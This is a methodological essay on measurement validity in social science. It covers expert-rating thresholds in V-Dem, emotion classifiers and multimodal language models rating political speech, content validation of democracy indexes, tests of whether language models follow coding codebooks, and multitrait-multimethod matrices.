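The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) usually asks about five experts to rate each country in each year. They rate, for example, how far the country was free from political killings, on a scale from 0 (the state kills opponents systematically) to 4 (such killings do not occur). The intermediate answers include "somewhat respected" and "mostly respected". Experts may understand these labels differently, so "Mary's 'somewhat' may be Bob's 'mostly'" (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues 2026, *The V–Dem Measurement Model*).

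Their model assumes that each country-year has a true position on a continuous scale. An expert perceives that position with some random error, then chooses an answer according to her own thresholds. Suppose two countries are both at 1.2 (the numbers are invented). Mary rates the first and answers "mostly", or 3, for anything above 1.0. Bob rates the second and requires 1.5 for a 3, so he answers 2. The first country looks freer only because Mary's threshold for a 3 is lower than Bob's.

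Estimating the thresholds requires cases that several experts have rated. Some of the project's experts rate a second country over a long period, and others rate several additional countries for a single year. Few people know enough to do either, so since 2016 the project has also used anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries that anyone can rate without special knowledge. If Mary repeatedly gives higher answers than Bob to the same descriptions, the model estimates lower thresholds for her and corrects for the difference. It also gives more weight to experts whose ratings are more reliable.

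Most experts still rate only one country, so the model uses other experts' ratings to help estimate their thresholds. It assumes that an expert's thresholds are close to those of other experts on the same country, and that each country's average thresholds are fairly close to the world's. If one Dutch expert also rates Belgium, her ratings would therefore provide some information about her Dutch colleagues' thresholds.

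The model also needs a starting guess for every country-year. When Pemstein and colleagues started every country at the middle of the scale, the model pulled countries with high ratings and little overlap towards the middle. The estimate for the Netherlands fell in 2013–2014, although that was the only period in which all the experts agreed that the country was free from political killings. Pemstein and colleagues now start from the experts' average rating, and the model moves away from it where the overlapping ratings support a different estimate. This fixes the error for the Netherlands, but they acknowledge that where there is little overlap, the model can't detect differences in experts' standards and leaves them uncorrected.

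Comparisons over time cause similar difficulties. The data go back to 1789 for some countries, and usually a single expert rates the whole period before 1900. The project also had these historical experts rate 1900–1920, which other experts had already rated. Many of the historical experts gave higher scores for the same countries and years than the other experts did, probably because they were used to worse governments. The project now shifts their ratings by the average difference before using them as a starting guess. If the historical experts averaged 2.5 and the others 1.5, it would subtract 1.

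This is an adjusted common indicator of the kind Moene and Wallerstein used, but it is easier to defend because the size of the adjustment comes from ratings of the same cases. The adjustment still assumes that an expert whose standards were a point too lenient for 1910 was equally lenient for 1820, which nobody can check in the same way. The model also does not correct most mistakes that experts share. An expert may also judge her own country by a different standard than she applies to an imaginary one, and the vignettes would then give the wrong correction.

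### Whether "fear" means the same thing in different datasets

Researchers can compare classifiers as V-Dem compares experts, by having them score the same cases. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, did this for five emotions labelled in each of three public collections of English text: GoEmotions (Reddit comments), XED (film subtitles) and BRIGHTER (social media posts). They trained a small language model, RoBERTa-base, with a separate output for each collection, so that each text got three scores for each emotion.

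On the same 2,765 social media texts, the output trained on BRIGHTER labelled 71 percent as fearful and the one trained on GoEmotions labelled 8 percent. Yet the rank correlation between their scores was 0.90, so the two outputs ranked the texts similarly but differed in how fearful a text had to be to receive the label.

Much of this kind of disagreement resembles a difference in intercept. Emotions are more common in some collections than in others, and a classifier trained on a collection where fear is common gives fear higher probabilities. In the simplest case, one classifier's odds are always the same multiple of the other's. If the multiple is 20, a probability of 0.10 (odds of 1 to 9) becomes 0.69 (odds of 20 to 9). Across 30 comparisons, the average gap between two outputs' probabilities was 0.193. Adjusting for how common each emotion was in the training labels halved the gap to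 0.096, and choosing the best constant for each comparison reduced it to 0.076. More flexible corrections that preserved the texts' ranking reduced it only slightly more.

Surprise was a worse case because the classifiers ranked the texts differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.33 in the weakest comparison. One text read, "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won." For surprise, it ranked above about 77 percent of the texts in the XED output but only 5 percent in the BRIGHTER output. No correction that preserves order can reconcile those rankings.

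The choice of training labels could also reverse a finding. Öhman and Koufakou compared tweets collected for 2016 and 2017, using ranks instead of scores to remove differences of scale. Measured surprise was higher in the 2016 tweets when the classifier was trained on BRIGHTER, higher in the 2017 tweets when it was trained on XED, and not clearly different when it was trained on GoEmotions. The differences were small, at most 2.4 percentage points of rank. Human labels showed almost equal surprise in both years, so they do not establish which classifier was right.

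These results may arise because the people who labelled the three collections had different ideas of surprise, or because the collections contain different kinds of text and a classifier trained on film dialogue performs badly on tweets. Either way, the name of the label is a poor guide to what the scores measure. Close agreement between two classifiers is also not enough to show that they measure the same thing. In 23 of the 30 comparisons, the outputs had a rank correlation of at least 0.70, but in 15 of those 23, the classifier moved to the other collection had at most half the native classifier's ability to separate texts that people had labelled with the emotion from the rest.

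### From actors to parliament

Multimodal language models can process images and sound as well as text, so a researcher can use one to rate arousal in a video of a speech. Transcripts are a poor substitute for video. When people rated the same Canadian speeches from transcripts and from video, the two sets of arousal ratings barely agreed. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht 2026) tested whether models could rate arousal from video in two very different settings.

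The first collection has 1,248 recordings, in each of which one of 24 actors speaks one of two neutral sentences, such as "Kids are talking by the door", in a prescribed emotion. Ten people rated the intensity of each recording. The second has 595 excerpts from speeches in the Canadian House of Commons, which people had also rated from video. Licht tested the models on part of each collection and converted their answers into scores using the probability-weighted average. The models were several versions of Google's Gemini Flash and Alibaba's Qwen Omni, plus the TowerVideo models, all released in 2024 or 2025.

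| | Actors | Parliament |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recordings in the test | 624 | 314 |
| Best model | Qwen 3 Omni Thinking | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| The same, corrected for unreliable ratings | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Root mean squared error (0–1 scale) | 0.134 | 0.135 |
| Error from giving every recording the average rating | 0.145 | 0.123 |

Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the drop, because correcting for it leaves the gap just as wide. The equally small errors in both settings are misleading. The models' scores for the parliamentary speeches clustered near the average human rating, and a program that gave every speech that average would have made smaller errors than the best model, even though it couldn't tell a heated speech from a calm one.

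A correlation also tends to fall when the cases are more alike. The last row of the table shows the approximate standard deviation of the human ratings, which is only slightly smaller for parliament. That difference alone would lower a correlation of 0.72 to about 0.66, so most of the drop must have another cause.

Licht tested one possible explanation, the conditions in which the speeches were filmed. Canadian members speak from their seats, often without facing the camera, while colleagues move and interrupt around them. For 150 of the speeches, Licht filtered out background noise and painted everything except the speaker white, but this did not reliably help. With no scored examples in the prompt, the correlation for Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B rose from 0.36 to 0.40, while that for Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed and that for the smaller Qwen 2.5 Omni 3B fell from 0.42 to 0.35. The cleaning did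 not change which way speakers faced, so posture may still matter. Actors told to perform anger may also display it more plainly than politicians do.

Whatever the cause, a researcher who had validated a model only on the actors would have trusted its scores for parliament far too much. Good performance on text also doesn't guarantee equally good performance on video. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the valence of the parliamentary speeches, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 using the transcripts and at 0.60 using the videos.

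### Results from newer models

More recent studies have tested newer models on video, but on different tasks. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) covers both the emotion a video expresses and the emotion it evokes. Qwen3.5-VL-9B, which processes the pictures without the sound, scored 56 percent for arousal on one and 60 percent on the other. These percentages can't be compared directly with Licht's correlations.

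In *What Does the Model See?*, Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026) had six open models, among them Gemma 4 and MiniCPM-o 4.5, classify news videos from TikTok, hateful videos and clips from sitcoms. They kept the instructions the same but varied the input, such as the extracted words, the video or both. On seven judgements about the news, including whether a story was about conflict, three models did better with the extracted words and three with the video. Giving a model both rarely helped much.

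Even with the most accurate practical input for each model, 45 percent of the estimates of how common something was in the videos differed from the human figure by more than ten percentage points. A researcher who validates a model on transcripts therefore has to validate it again if she switches to video, even if the recordings and the codebook stay the same. Pipal and colleagues did not test arousal, so their results do not show whether current models have closed the gap that Licht found.

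### Bias measured against people who may be biased

Licht also checked five of the models for gender bias by comparing their average errors for men and women. In the recordings of actors, all five rated arousal lower than people did, and four underrated men clearly more than women. The difference ranged from almost nothing for Qwen 3 Omni Thinking to 0.08 on a 0–1 scale for Qwen 3 Omni Instruct. In the parliamentary recordings, three models underrated men more than women, and a fourth overrated women more than men. The fifth, Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B, had the opposite bias and made men seem more aroused relative to women.

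The evidence is weaker than the reported significance tests suggest, because they treat 120 random resamples of the same recordings as independent evidence, which makes even a tiny difference look certain. The test recordings came from only about a dozen actors. When Licht accounted for the similarity between recordings of the same actor, the difference remained statistically significant for two of the five models.

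The human ratings used as the standard of comparison may also be biased. The raters scored female actors about 0.055 higher than male actors who performed the same sentence with the same emotion and instructed intensity. The women may have performed more intensely, or the raters may have perceived women as more emotional. Qwen 3 Omni Instruct's gap was 0.080 larger than the raters', or about 0.135 in total. Because the true gap is unknown, we can't tell how much of the model's gap is error.

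| True gap between women and men | Error in the human gap | Error in the model's gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.055 too large | 0.135 too large |
| 0.055 | None | 0.080 too large |
| 0.135 | 0.080 too small | None |

Licht discusses the first two possibilities, that the raters were biased and the model added to their bias, or that they were accurate and the model introduced its own. The possibility in the last row seems less likely, because the raters would have had to miss more than half of a real difference, but the ratings don't rule it out.

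In parliament, male and female members give different speeches in different debates, so Licht could not estimate how much of the gender gap in the human ratings was bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated women about 0.03 higher relative to men than the human raters did, and the data do not show which was closer to the truth.

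## Content validation: does the measure cover the concept?

A researcher can find some faults in a measure before scoring any cases by comparing the scoring procedure with her definition of the concept. Adcock and Collier call this content validation, and in *Measurement Validity* they reduce it to two questions: does the indicator omit anything essential to the systematized concept, and does it include anything that doesn't belong to the concept?

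Testers developed content validation because purely statistical checks can miss both faults. For example, indexes of democracy that all ignored the same half of the population could still agree closely with one another.

### Democracies where women could not vote

Several leading measures of democracy left out women's suffrage. In *Women's Suffrage in the Measurement of Democracy*, Paxton (2000) compared how prominent scholars, including Samuel Huntington and Kenneth Bollen, defined democracy with the indicators they used to measure it. Their definitions in effect required that all adults could vote, but their indicators considered only men. Paxton tested each measure against the scholar's own definition rather than a new one, so nobody could reply that he meant something else by democracy.

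Leaving women out of the suffrage requirement changes when a country meets it only if women gained the vote later than men. Swiss men gained the vote in federal elections in 1848 and Swiss women in 1971, so Switzerland meets the requirement 123 years later if women count. Paxton showed that the omission can alter the dates of transitions to democracy, the account of how democracy spread, and conclusions about its causes. Dating the Swiss transition to 1971 instead of 1848, for example, changes the test of a theory that industrialisation leads to democracy. Adcock and Collier report that Paxton's revised indicator gave substantially different findings.

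Paxton suggested graded measures as a possible solution. In *A Half-Century of Suffrage*, Paxton, Bollen and colleagues (2003) later measured the extent of suffrage in most countries for each year from 1950 to 2000. If suffrage is measured as the share of adults who may vote, a country that excludes women scores about 50% instead of 0% or 100%.

### A democracy score that rises with the number of parties

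Tatu Vanhanen's index has the opposite fault. His definition of democracy included political competition, which he measured partly by the percentage of votes won by parties other than the largest. This figure comes directly from election results, so nobody has to judge how competitive a country's politics are. It also works well for dictatorships, since a ruling party that claims 99 percent of the vote produces a score of 1.

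Bollen and Michael Coppedge objected that the figure also reflects the structure of the party system, which is a different concept. In this invented example, all three elections are equally free and fair.

| Country | Election result | Largest party's share | Competition score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | Two large parties, close result | 52% | 48 |
| U | Eight parties, none dominant | 25% | 75 |
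| V | Two large parties, popular government re-elected | 65% | 35 |

Country U scores more than twice as high as country V because its voters split their votes among more parties. A researcher who used these scores to test whether democracy makes governments unstable might find only that governments with many parties are unstable.

Dropping the component would remove the party system from the index but leave competition unmeasured. Vanhanen could instead say that by competition he meant a wide spread of votes, but he would then have to explain why country V becomes less democratic when its government becomes more popular.

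### When the scores look absurd

Researchers who know their cases well often start with a classification they can't believe and trace it back to the indicator that produced it. Guillermo O'Donnell did this in 1996 with the idea of a consolidated democracy, meaning roughly one that has become secure. Some scholars had suggested treating a democracy's survival of severe crises as evidence that it was consolidated. O'Donnell pointed out that, by this test, some Latin American democracies would count as more consolidated than those of southern Europe, a result he considered absurd enough to discredit the test.

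The argument depends on agreement that southern Europe's democracies were more secure. A defender of the indicator could deny this, since a regime that has survived several crises may be tougher than one that has faced none. But a regime can only withstand crises that happen to it, so the indicator partly measures bad luck, which has nothing to do with consolidation. This objection makes O'Donnell's conclusion look stronger because it holds regardless of which democracies were more secure.

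The researcher may respond by changing the indicator, the definition or both, a process that the sociologist Charles Ragin calls "double fitting". But if she revises the indicator whenever a score surprises her, the scores will end up repeating her prior opinions. A surprising score is a good reason to check whether the indicator omits part of the concept or includes something outside it. If she finds neither problem, she should consider that she may have been wrong about the country.

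### How complete does an indicator have to be?

The methodologists Carmines and Zeller thought content validation was extremely difficult for abstract concepts. Adcock and Collier agree that it is harder for abstract concepts, but think it is workable if the researcher has written down her systematized concept, because she can then check the indicator against a definite statement.

Writing down the definition of a concept can take a lot of work. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith compare four codebooks whose definitions of "protest" range from about 40 words to more than 700. One requires at least three participants, while another sets no minimum. One excludes events where the protesters are violent, and others include them. Coders could therefore correctly count angry young people smashing shop windows as a protest in one dataset and correctly exclude them from another.

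A protest codebook that doesn't mention violence is worse than one that either includes or excludes violent events. Halterman and Keith made this conceptual mistake part of a simulation in which peaceful protests raised an outcome by 1 point and violent events lowered it by 5. Even coders who followed the codebook perfectly had no reason to separate the two.

Halterman and Keith suggest a practical way to test whether a codebook is complete, which is to check that two experts working separately, with only the codebook as a guide, agree almost perfectly. They acknowledge that this is a demanding standard. However, an incomplete codebook can still pass, because two experts trained in the same field may share an assumption that the codebook never states.

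Each rule added to an indicator takes time, and at some point a fuller indicator is no longer worth the effort. Adcock and Collier let the researcher judge where that point is, but recommend checking whether a change to the indicator alters the scores. For example, including women's suffrage makes a large difference in a history of democracy since 1800 but would make almost none in a study of Europe since 2000.

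Even an indicator that covers the concept perfectly can produce bad scores if the coder applies it incorrectly. When the coder is a language model, a particular danger is that it will base its scores on something other than the codebook.

### Do models follow the codebook?

One codebook for political violence in Pakistan defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a crowd that becomes violent, but generally excludes clashes with the police. Most people would say a mob rioted if it beat police officers who had raided a gambling den, but the codebook gives this example and classifies it as a "violent political demonstration".

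Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested whether models follow definitions like this one or fall back on the everyday meaning of the label. They used the Pakistan codebook and two others, one for protests in the United States and one for statements in party manifestos. They tested four small, open models: Mistral 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B.

Some of Halterman and Keith's tests need no human codes. They check whether a model returns only labels that exist in the codebook, recognises a definition copied from it word for word, and correctly labels the codebook's own examples. Three of the four models did well on these tests, but OLMo did badly. All four changed some of their answers when the same categories were listed in a different order, which should make no difference.

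For a harder test, Halterman and Keith added a rule to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the document. They tried all four combinations of original and altered codebooks and documents. The label should change only when both the rule and the elephant are present. A model that ignores the rule can still get three of the four right, so they also counted how often each model got all four right. Mistral 7B and Llama did poorly.

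They also replaced the label names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", and separately swapped the names so that each appeared above another category's definition. A model that relied only on the definitions would do equally well in every version. Both models did worse with neutral or swapped names, so they were relying partly on the names.

Halterman and Keith measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a collection contains 60 reports of riots, and a model labels 40 reports as riots, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 30/40, or 0.75, and its recall is 30/60, or 0.50.

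F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / 1.25 = 0.60

The table gives F1 scores averaged over the categories, with common categories counting more. The last column shows scores for Mistral 7B after further training on thousands of human-coded examples.

| Codebook | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violence in Pakistan | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
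| US protests | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Party manifestos | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

Mistral's score on the Pakistan data fell to 0.20 when the prompt contained only the label names and short definitions, without examples or clarifications. It scored 0.29 with the names alone, so adding the definitions apparently made it slightly worse. In the manifesto data, it labelled a statement in favour of education spending as support for welfare "or" support for education, although the codebook excludes education from the welfare category.

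Training helped a great deal with the Pakistan codebook, but that doesn't show whether the model follows the definitions. A model trained on 20,978 coded examples may learn which codes people usually assign without learning the rule behind them. The exclusion and swapped-label tests would be worth repeating after training.

### Later tests

These models are now old, but a more recent study of similarly small ones found much the same problem. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters code what one political actor does to another. The codebook makes fine distinctions. For example, announcing a hunger strike is coded as "threaten", carrying it out as "protest", and ending it after negotiations as "yield". A model that reacts only to the words "hunger strike" will give all three the same code and get two of them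 wrong.

Adding detail to the codebook raised the average F1 from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with examples and rules for difficult cases. But reversing the order of the entries in the fullest codebook changed 21 percent of the codes in a set of 312 texts. Accuracy barely changed (0.619 before and 0.625 after), so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed the effect of entry order.

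He and colleagues also swapped the label names, and F1 fell to 0.08 with the fullest codebook. That figure overstates the problem, because the prompt's instructions, definitions and examples still used some of the original names. A model that gave the old label may have been following those parts of the prompt.

Definitions seem to help larger models more. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, turned three codebooks from experimental economics into prompts for GPT 5.4, GPT 5.4-nano and two Qwen 3.5 models. One task was to recognise promises, a concept that any model's training text will include. The other two were to judge how many steps of strategic reasoning a player had used, on a technical scale that appears in few texts. The models agreed with human coders on 82 to 88 percent of items across the tasks. Detailed instructions helped much more with strategic reasoning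 than with promises, and the larger models benefited most.

This is encouraging, because a model can't easily score an unfamiliar concept from the everyday meaning of its name. But Çelebi and Penczynski kept only items on which two human coders had agreed, which probably removed many of the hard cases. They also didn't swap labels or add exclusion rules. Their results show that large models use a codebook's content, but leave open whether the models follow it when it conflicts with ordinary usage, as it does for the mob at the gambling den.

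### The right code for the wrong reason

Pita warned that a model may assign the right codes while responding to something that only accompanies the construct. In his story, a robot and a boy find an inscription in a cave. The robot concludes that it is a warning because it mentions a deep path, a stone that closed and a last breath. The boy has learned that a warning turns the reader away from the dead, while a consecration keeps the bond with them. He reads the inscription as a consecration because nothing in it turns the reader back and it ends with an instruction to follow the names of the dead. The robot's method would work on most real warnings, since they also mention death. Its agreement with the boy on those cases would not reveal that it had never considered how a warning differs from a consecration.

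Pita's evidence comes from earlier studies. McCoy and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on pairs that shared most of their words but lacked that relation. The models had learned to rely on shared words, and their accuracy fell below 10 percent, while guessing would have given 50 percent. Pita also cites Matz and colleagues on speed-dating transcripts, where people and a model made the same mistake, and Ashwin and colleagues on refugee interviews, where models' errors varied with who was speaking.

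He also argues that the wording of a prompt can reverse the direction of a model's errors. His main example is the moral value of authority. When Rathje and colleagues asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each moral value, it found only about 15 percent of the comments that human coders had marked as expressing authority. Bulla and colleagues showed GPT-4 all the values together and asked which applied. It used "authority" so freely that people had marked only 13 to 19 percent of the comments it marked.

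Those two results come from separate studies, so the prompt may not be the only difference between them. Abdurahman and colleagues reduce this problem by changing the prompt while keeping the texts the same. Their model applied the label "authority" to 96 percent more comments than people did, but to 38 percent fewer than people did once the prompt included worked examples.

The reversal shows that a researcher can't trust such a model to count appeals to authority. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on a correlate of authority, since a model could detect the right feature and still change its threshold for counting a comment. Adding examples also does more than reword the prompt, because examples give a coder new information about the category. When Çelebi and Penczynski changed only the format, framing and wording of their prompts, GPT 5.4's accuracy did not change significantly.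 This kind of instability may therefore be less of a problem with newer models and fuller instructions, at least for the concepts in their study.

### Scoring one sentence by its components

In Pita's remedy, which he calls grain calibration, the researcher splits the definition into components and turns each into yes-or-no questions, instead of asking the model for a single code. The model answers each question and quotes the words that support its answer. A stated rule then combines the answers.

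Suppose the researcher defines negativity as stated or implied criticism of an opposing candidate. A candidate then says of his rival, "Senator Hale had a lovely summer, with four holidays and not one vote on flood relief." This quotation and the answers below are invented.

| Question | Answer | Supporting words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the text refer to an opposing candidate? | Yes | "Senator Hale" |
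| Does it attribute conduct or a quality to her? | Yes | "four holidays and not one vote on flood relief" |
| Does it present this as a fault, openly or by implication? | Yes | "a lovely summer", set against "not one vote on flood relief" |

The definition makes every component necessary, so a text counts as negative only if all three answers are yes. This text qualifies, but a model that relied on gloomy vocabulary would probably miss it because "lovely" and "holidays" are cheerful words. The same model might wrongly mark "Senator Hale and I both wept at the ruined homes" as negative, even though the answer to the last question is no.

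The separate answers also help the researcher find mistakes. If the model answers "no" to the last question about the holidays, she knows it missed the sarcasm, and she can add an instruction about ironic praise. If she had asked only for a negativity score and received a 2 out of 10, she would not know whether the model had missed the sarcasm or failed to identify Hale as the opponent.

Pita would normally estimate how much each answer should count by fitting the rule to human codes. The researcher would then compare the estimated weights with her theory and revise the questions if an essential component had almost no weight. This check needs suitable texts. For example, if nearly every ad that mentions an opponent also attacks him, the human codes contain little information about whether the last question matters.

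The last question is the hardest, and splitting the definition has not made it much easier, because the model still has to recognise criticism, which is most of what the researcher wanted to measure. The model could also use a shortcut, such as treating any mention of holidays as an attack. The quotation does not prove how the model reached its answer, because it may have produced the answer first and then selected words to support it. Pita advises splitting the definition until the model can reliably answer each question from the wording of the text, but it is doubtful that any amount of splitting would achieve this for implied criticism.

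### Has anyone tested the remedy?

Pita presents no data and leaves a full demonstration, on moral values, to a later paper. The closest thing to a test is an older system that He and colleagues included in their comparison. Hu and colleagues, who designed it, wrote statements based on the codebook. A model scored how well each statement followed from the text, and a decision tree combined the scores, taking into account whether the action had happened or was only promised. The system had an F1 of 0.824, compared with an average of 0.633 for the prompted models with the fullest codebook.

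The comparison supports the idea that explicit steps can improve coding, but the systems also differed in other ways. Hu and colleagues designed theirs specifically for the task and used a different kind of model. A higher F1 also shows only better agreement with the human codes, and Pita argues that such agreement is not enough. A fairer test would give the same model either one question or several, and compare its performance on cheerful attacks and on gloomy texts that attack nobody.

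### Would a human coder pass?

Human coders usually record one code for a text without quoting the words that persuaded them or saying how they weighed one part of the definition against another, so a researcher who has only their codes can't tell whether they applied the definition either. Pita hypothesizes that a clear pattern of disagreement between the components and the human codes might sometimes reveal a fault in the human coding. He and colleagues did not give people the reordered or swapped codebooks, so we don't know how far human coders would have fallen short of the standard that the models failed to meet.

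Researchers have some reasons to trust human coders more than models. As Halterman and Keith observe, coders who don't understand a category can ask whether a labour strike counts as a protest, while a model will usually return a plausible label without asking. A researcher can also ask a coder to explain a code, although people, like models, may invent their reasons afterwards. A team of coders is also unlikely to share every bad habit, whereas a single model can repeat the same mistake in 200,000 ads.

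These are reasons to check models more urgently, but human coders need the same check. A researcher who plans to use human codes to test whether a model applies her definition should also have the coders answer the component questions, at least for a sample. Otherwise, a model that correctly codes the remark about Senator Hale's holidays could score lower because a coder mistook the remark for a compliment.

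## Convergent and discriminant validation: does the measure agree with the right things?

In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier describe two tests that compare a measure's scores with scores from other measures. The scores should agree with those from other indicators of the same concept (convergent validation) and agree less with those from indicators of different concepts (discriminant validation).

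A researcher needs both convergent and discriminant evidence, because a measure that correlates with related measures may correlate just as highly with measures of other things. In 1936 Robert Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence whose parts included memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of people's mental states. These three parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, which could be weak evidence of a common trait. But they correlated at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of general mental alertness, so there was no reason to think that the test measured a separate social kind of intelligence. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called this the classic case of a test that failed because it correlated too highly with something else.

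### Several traits, several methods

Campbell and Fiske pointed out that every score reflects both the trait a researcher wants to measure and the method she uses. For example, raters who like someone tend to rate him highly on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. In 1920 Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63, which he thought was far too high to be true.

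A researcher who measures one trait by one method can't separate the two influences. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The table below is part of a matrix they took from a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, in which schoolchildren rated one another's character and also took a word-association test. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

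| | Courtesy, peers | Honesty, peers | Courtesy, test | Honesty, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Courtesy, peers | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, peers | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero, but here the correlations are only 0.13 for courtesy and 0.12 for honesty. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. Courtesy fails this easy check, because the test's courtesy score correlates slightly better with the peers' ratings of honesty (0.14) than with their ratings of courtesy.

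A harder test requires a trait to correlate more strongly with itself across methods than with another trait measured by the same method. The peers' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate at 0.74, so the measures fail this test badly. With three or more traits, a researcher can also check whether the pattern of correlations among the traits is the same for each method.

Most of the 0.74 must come from something that the peers' ratings share with each other but not with the test. If there were no halo and the ratings correlated only because courteous children really are more honest, the correlations across methods would also be high, provided both methods measured both traits well.

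The test was also very unreliable, which lowers every correlation that involves it. To correct for random error in both measures, a researcher divides the correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For courtesy this gives 0.13 / √(0.82 × 0.28), or 0.27, which is still poor. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) count this mixing of random error with real differences as one of the original matrix's main weaknesses. They also note that the matrix came without formal significance tests.

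Campbell and Fiske described reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a continuum in between. Agreement between two runs of the same prompt is at the reliability end. Two language models that read the same transcript with the same prompt are not much more independent, and arguably the same is true of a model and a person who follow the same codebook. Agreement between scores from a transcript and scores from a video is stronger evidence of validity, because fewer shared mistakes could produce it.

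### Emotion in transcripts and on video

Cochrane, Rheault and colleagues (2022), in *The Automatic Analysis of Emotion in Political Speech Based on Transcripts*, collected data that fit this design. They drew roughly a thousand sentences at random from recordings of Question Period in the Canadian House of Commons between 2015 and 2017. The average clip lasted just under nine seconds and contained 23 words. Three doctoral students watched the clips and three others read the official transcripts. Both groups used the same instructions to rate valence and arousal from 0 to 10.

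Licht later averaged the ratings in each group and calculated the correlations for 627 excerpts. The matrix below gives his results, with reliabilities in brackets. Dashes replace the correlations between valence and arousal.

| | Valence, text | Arousal, text | Valence, video | Arousal, video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valence, text | (0.94) | | | |
| Arousal, text | – | (0.73) | | |
| Valence, video | 0.71 | – | (0.83) | |
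| Arousal, video | – | 0.12 | – | (0.83) |

People who read a sentence and people who watched it largely agreed about how positive it was (valence), but hardly at all about how intense it was (arousal). Correcting for random error raises the correlation to 0.80 for valence but only to 0.15 for arousal, so random error explains little of the disagreement about arousal. Different people rated the two versions, but that was also true for valence, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

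The dashes matter if a researcher wants to know whether valence and arousal are distinct in these ratings. If readers' arousal ratings correlated at −0.7 with their valence ratings, the readers would seem to be treating any harsh sentence as an intense one, and a researcher who used the arousal ratings would mostly be measuring valence again.

Emotional intensity in a transcript is therefore a poor substitute for emotional intensity in a speech. Even a language model that perfectly reproduced the readers' settled opinions would correlate with the viewers' ratings at only 0.12 / √0.73, or about 0.14. Its developer could truthfully report excellent agreement with human coders, but a historian who used it to find out when parliament became more heated could still get the wrong answer.

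The historian needs recordings unless she narrows her concept to intensity expressed in words, and even with these, the models that Licht tested on video did poorly. For debates that predate recording, she may have no good measure.

This evidence is limited because the excerpts were single sentences, and a reader with the whole speech might notice a speaker getting worked up. Cochrane and colleagues also relied on human readers, who judged intensity from the words. A model trained directly on viewers' ratings might use clues in the text that readers ignore, such as topics that usually lead to heated argument. But it would then be predicting intensity from the topic, and would be wrong about a calm speech on a contentious subject.

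### When indicators should disagree

Some scholars had proposed voter turnout as an indicator of democracy. Kenneth Bollen argued in 1980 that it measures political participation instead. Turnout can be nearly universal in a dictatorship that forces people to vote, and much lower in a free country where many citizens stay at home. Bollen found that turnout correlated only weakly with other proposed indicators of democracy, as we would expect if it measures a different concept.

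The weak correlation would mean little without that argument. Random numbers would also correlate weakly with every indicator of democracy, and so would turnout if governments reported it carelessly. The case is stronger if turnout also correlates strongly with other forms of participation, such as attending meetings or joining a campaign.

High correlations can count against a measure too. Suppose a researcher designs a democracy index to capture something that existing indexes omit, such as whether the army obeys the elected government. If her index correlates at 0.99 with the existing ones, it probably adds nothing to them.

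However, correlations shouldn't settle every question about concepts. In 1993 Bollen analysed four indicators of political liberties and four of democratic rule, and the eight did not separate into two groups. He combined them into one overall measure but kept the two concepts distinct, which seems right. Countries that allow a free press usually also hold fair elections, so the two are hard to tell apart in the data, but someone who studies the exceptions needs both concepts.

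A researcher can easily abuse this freedom by saying that two indicators measure the same concept if they agree and different concepts if they disagree. Adcock and Collier want her to have conceptual reasons for expecting agreement, and it would help to write those reasons down before she calculates anything.

A researcher with only a few cases can use the same logic without calculating correlations. She might classify five regimes once from newspaper reports and again from interviews with opposition politicians, then look for countries where the two classifications differ. Since she knows each country well, she may be able to find out why, which is difficult with 150 countries.

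### How shared bias raises a correlation

Two indicators can agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose one compiler rates every country on two aspects of democracy, and his political sympathies affect both ratings. Each rating has a loading of 0.8 on democracy and 0.5 on his sympathies, and the rest is random error. If all the variables have a standard deviation of 1 and his sympathies are unrelated to democracy, the correlation between the two ratings is:

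*r* = (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89

A correlation of 0.89 looks like excellent convergent evidence, but 0.25 of it, or more than a quarter, comes from the bias.

Nobody could know that from these two ratings alone. A latent-variable model can separate the two parts if it also includes other indicators that don't share the bias. It treats democracy as an unobserved variable that influences all the indicators, and estimates the loadings that best reproduce their correlations.

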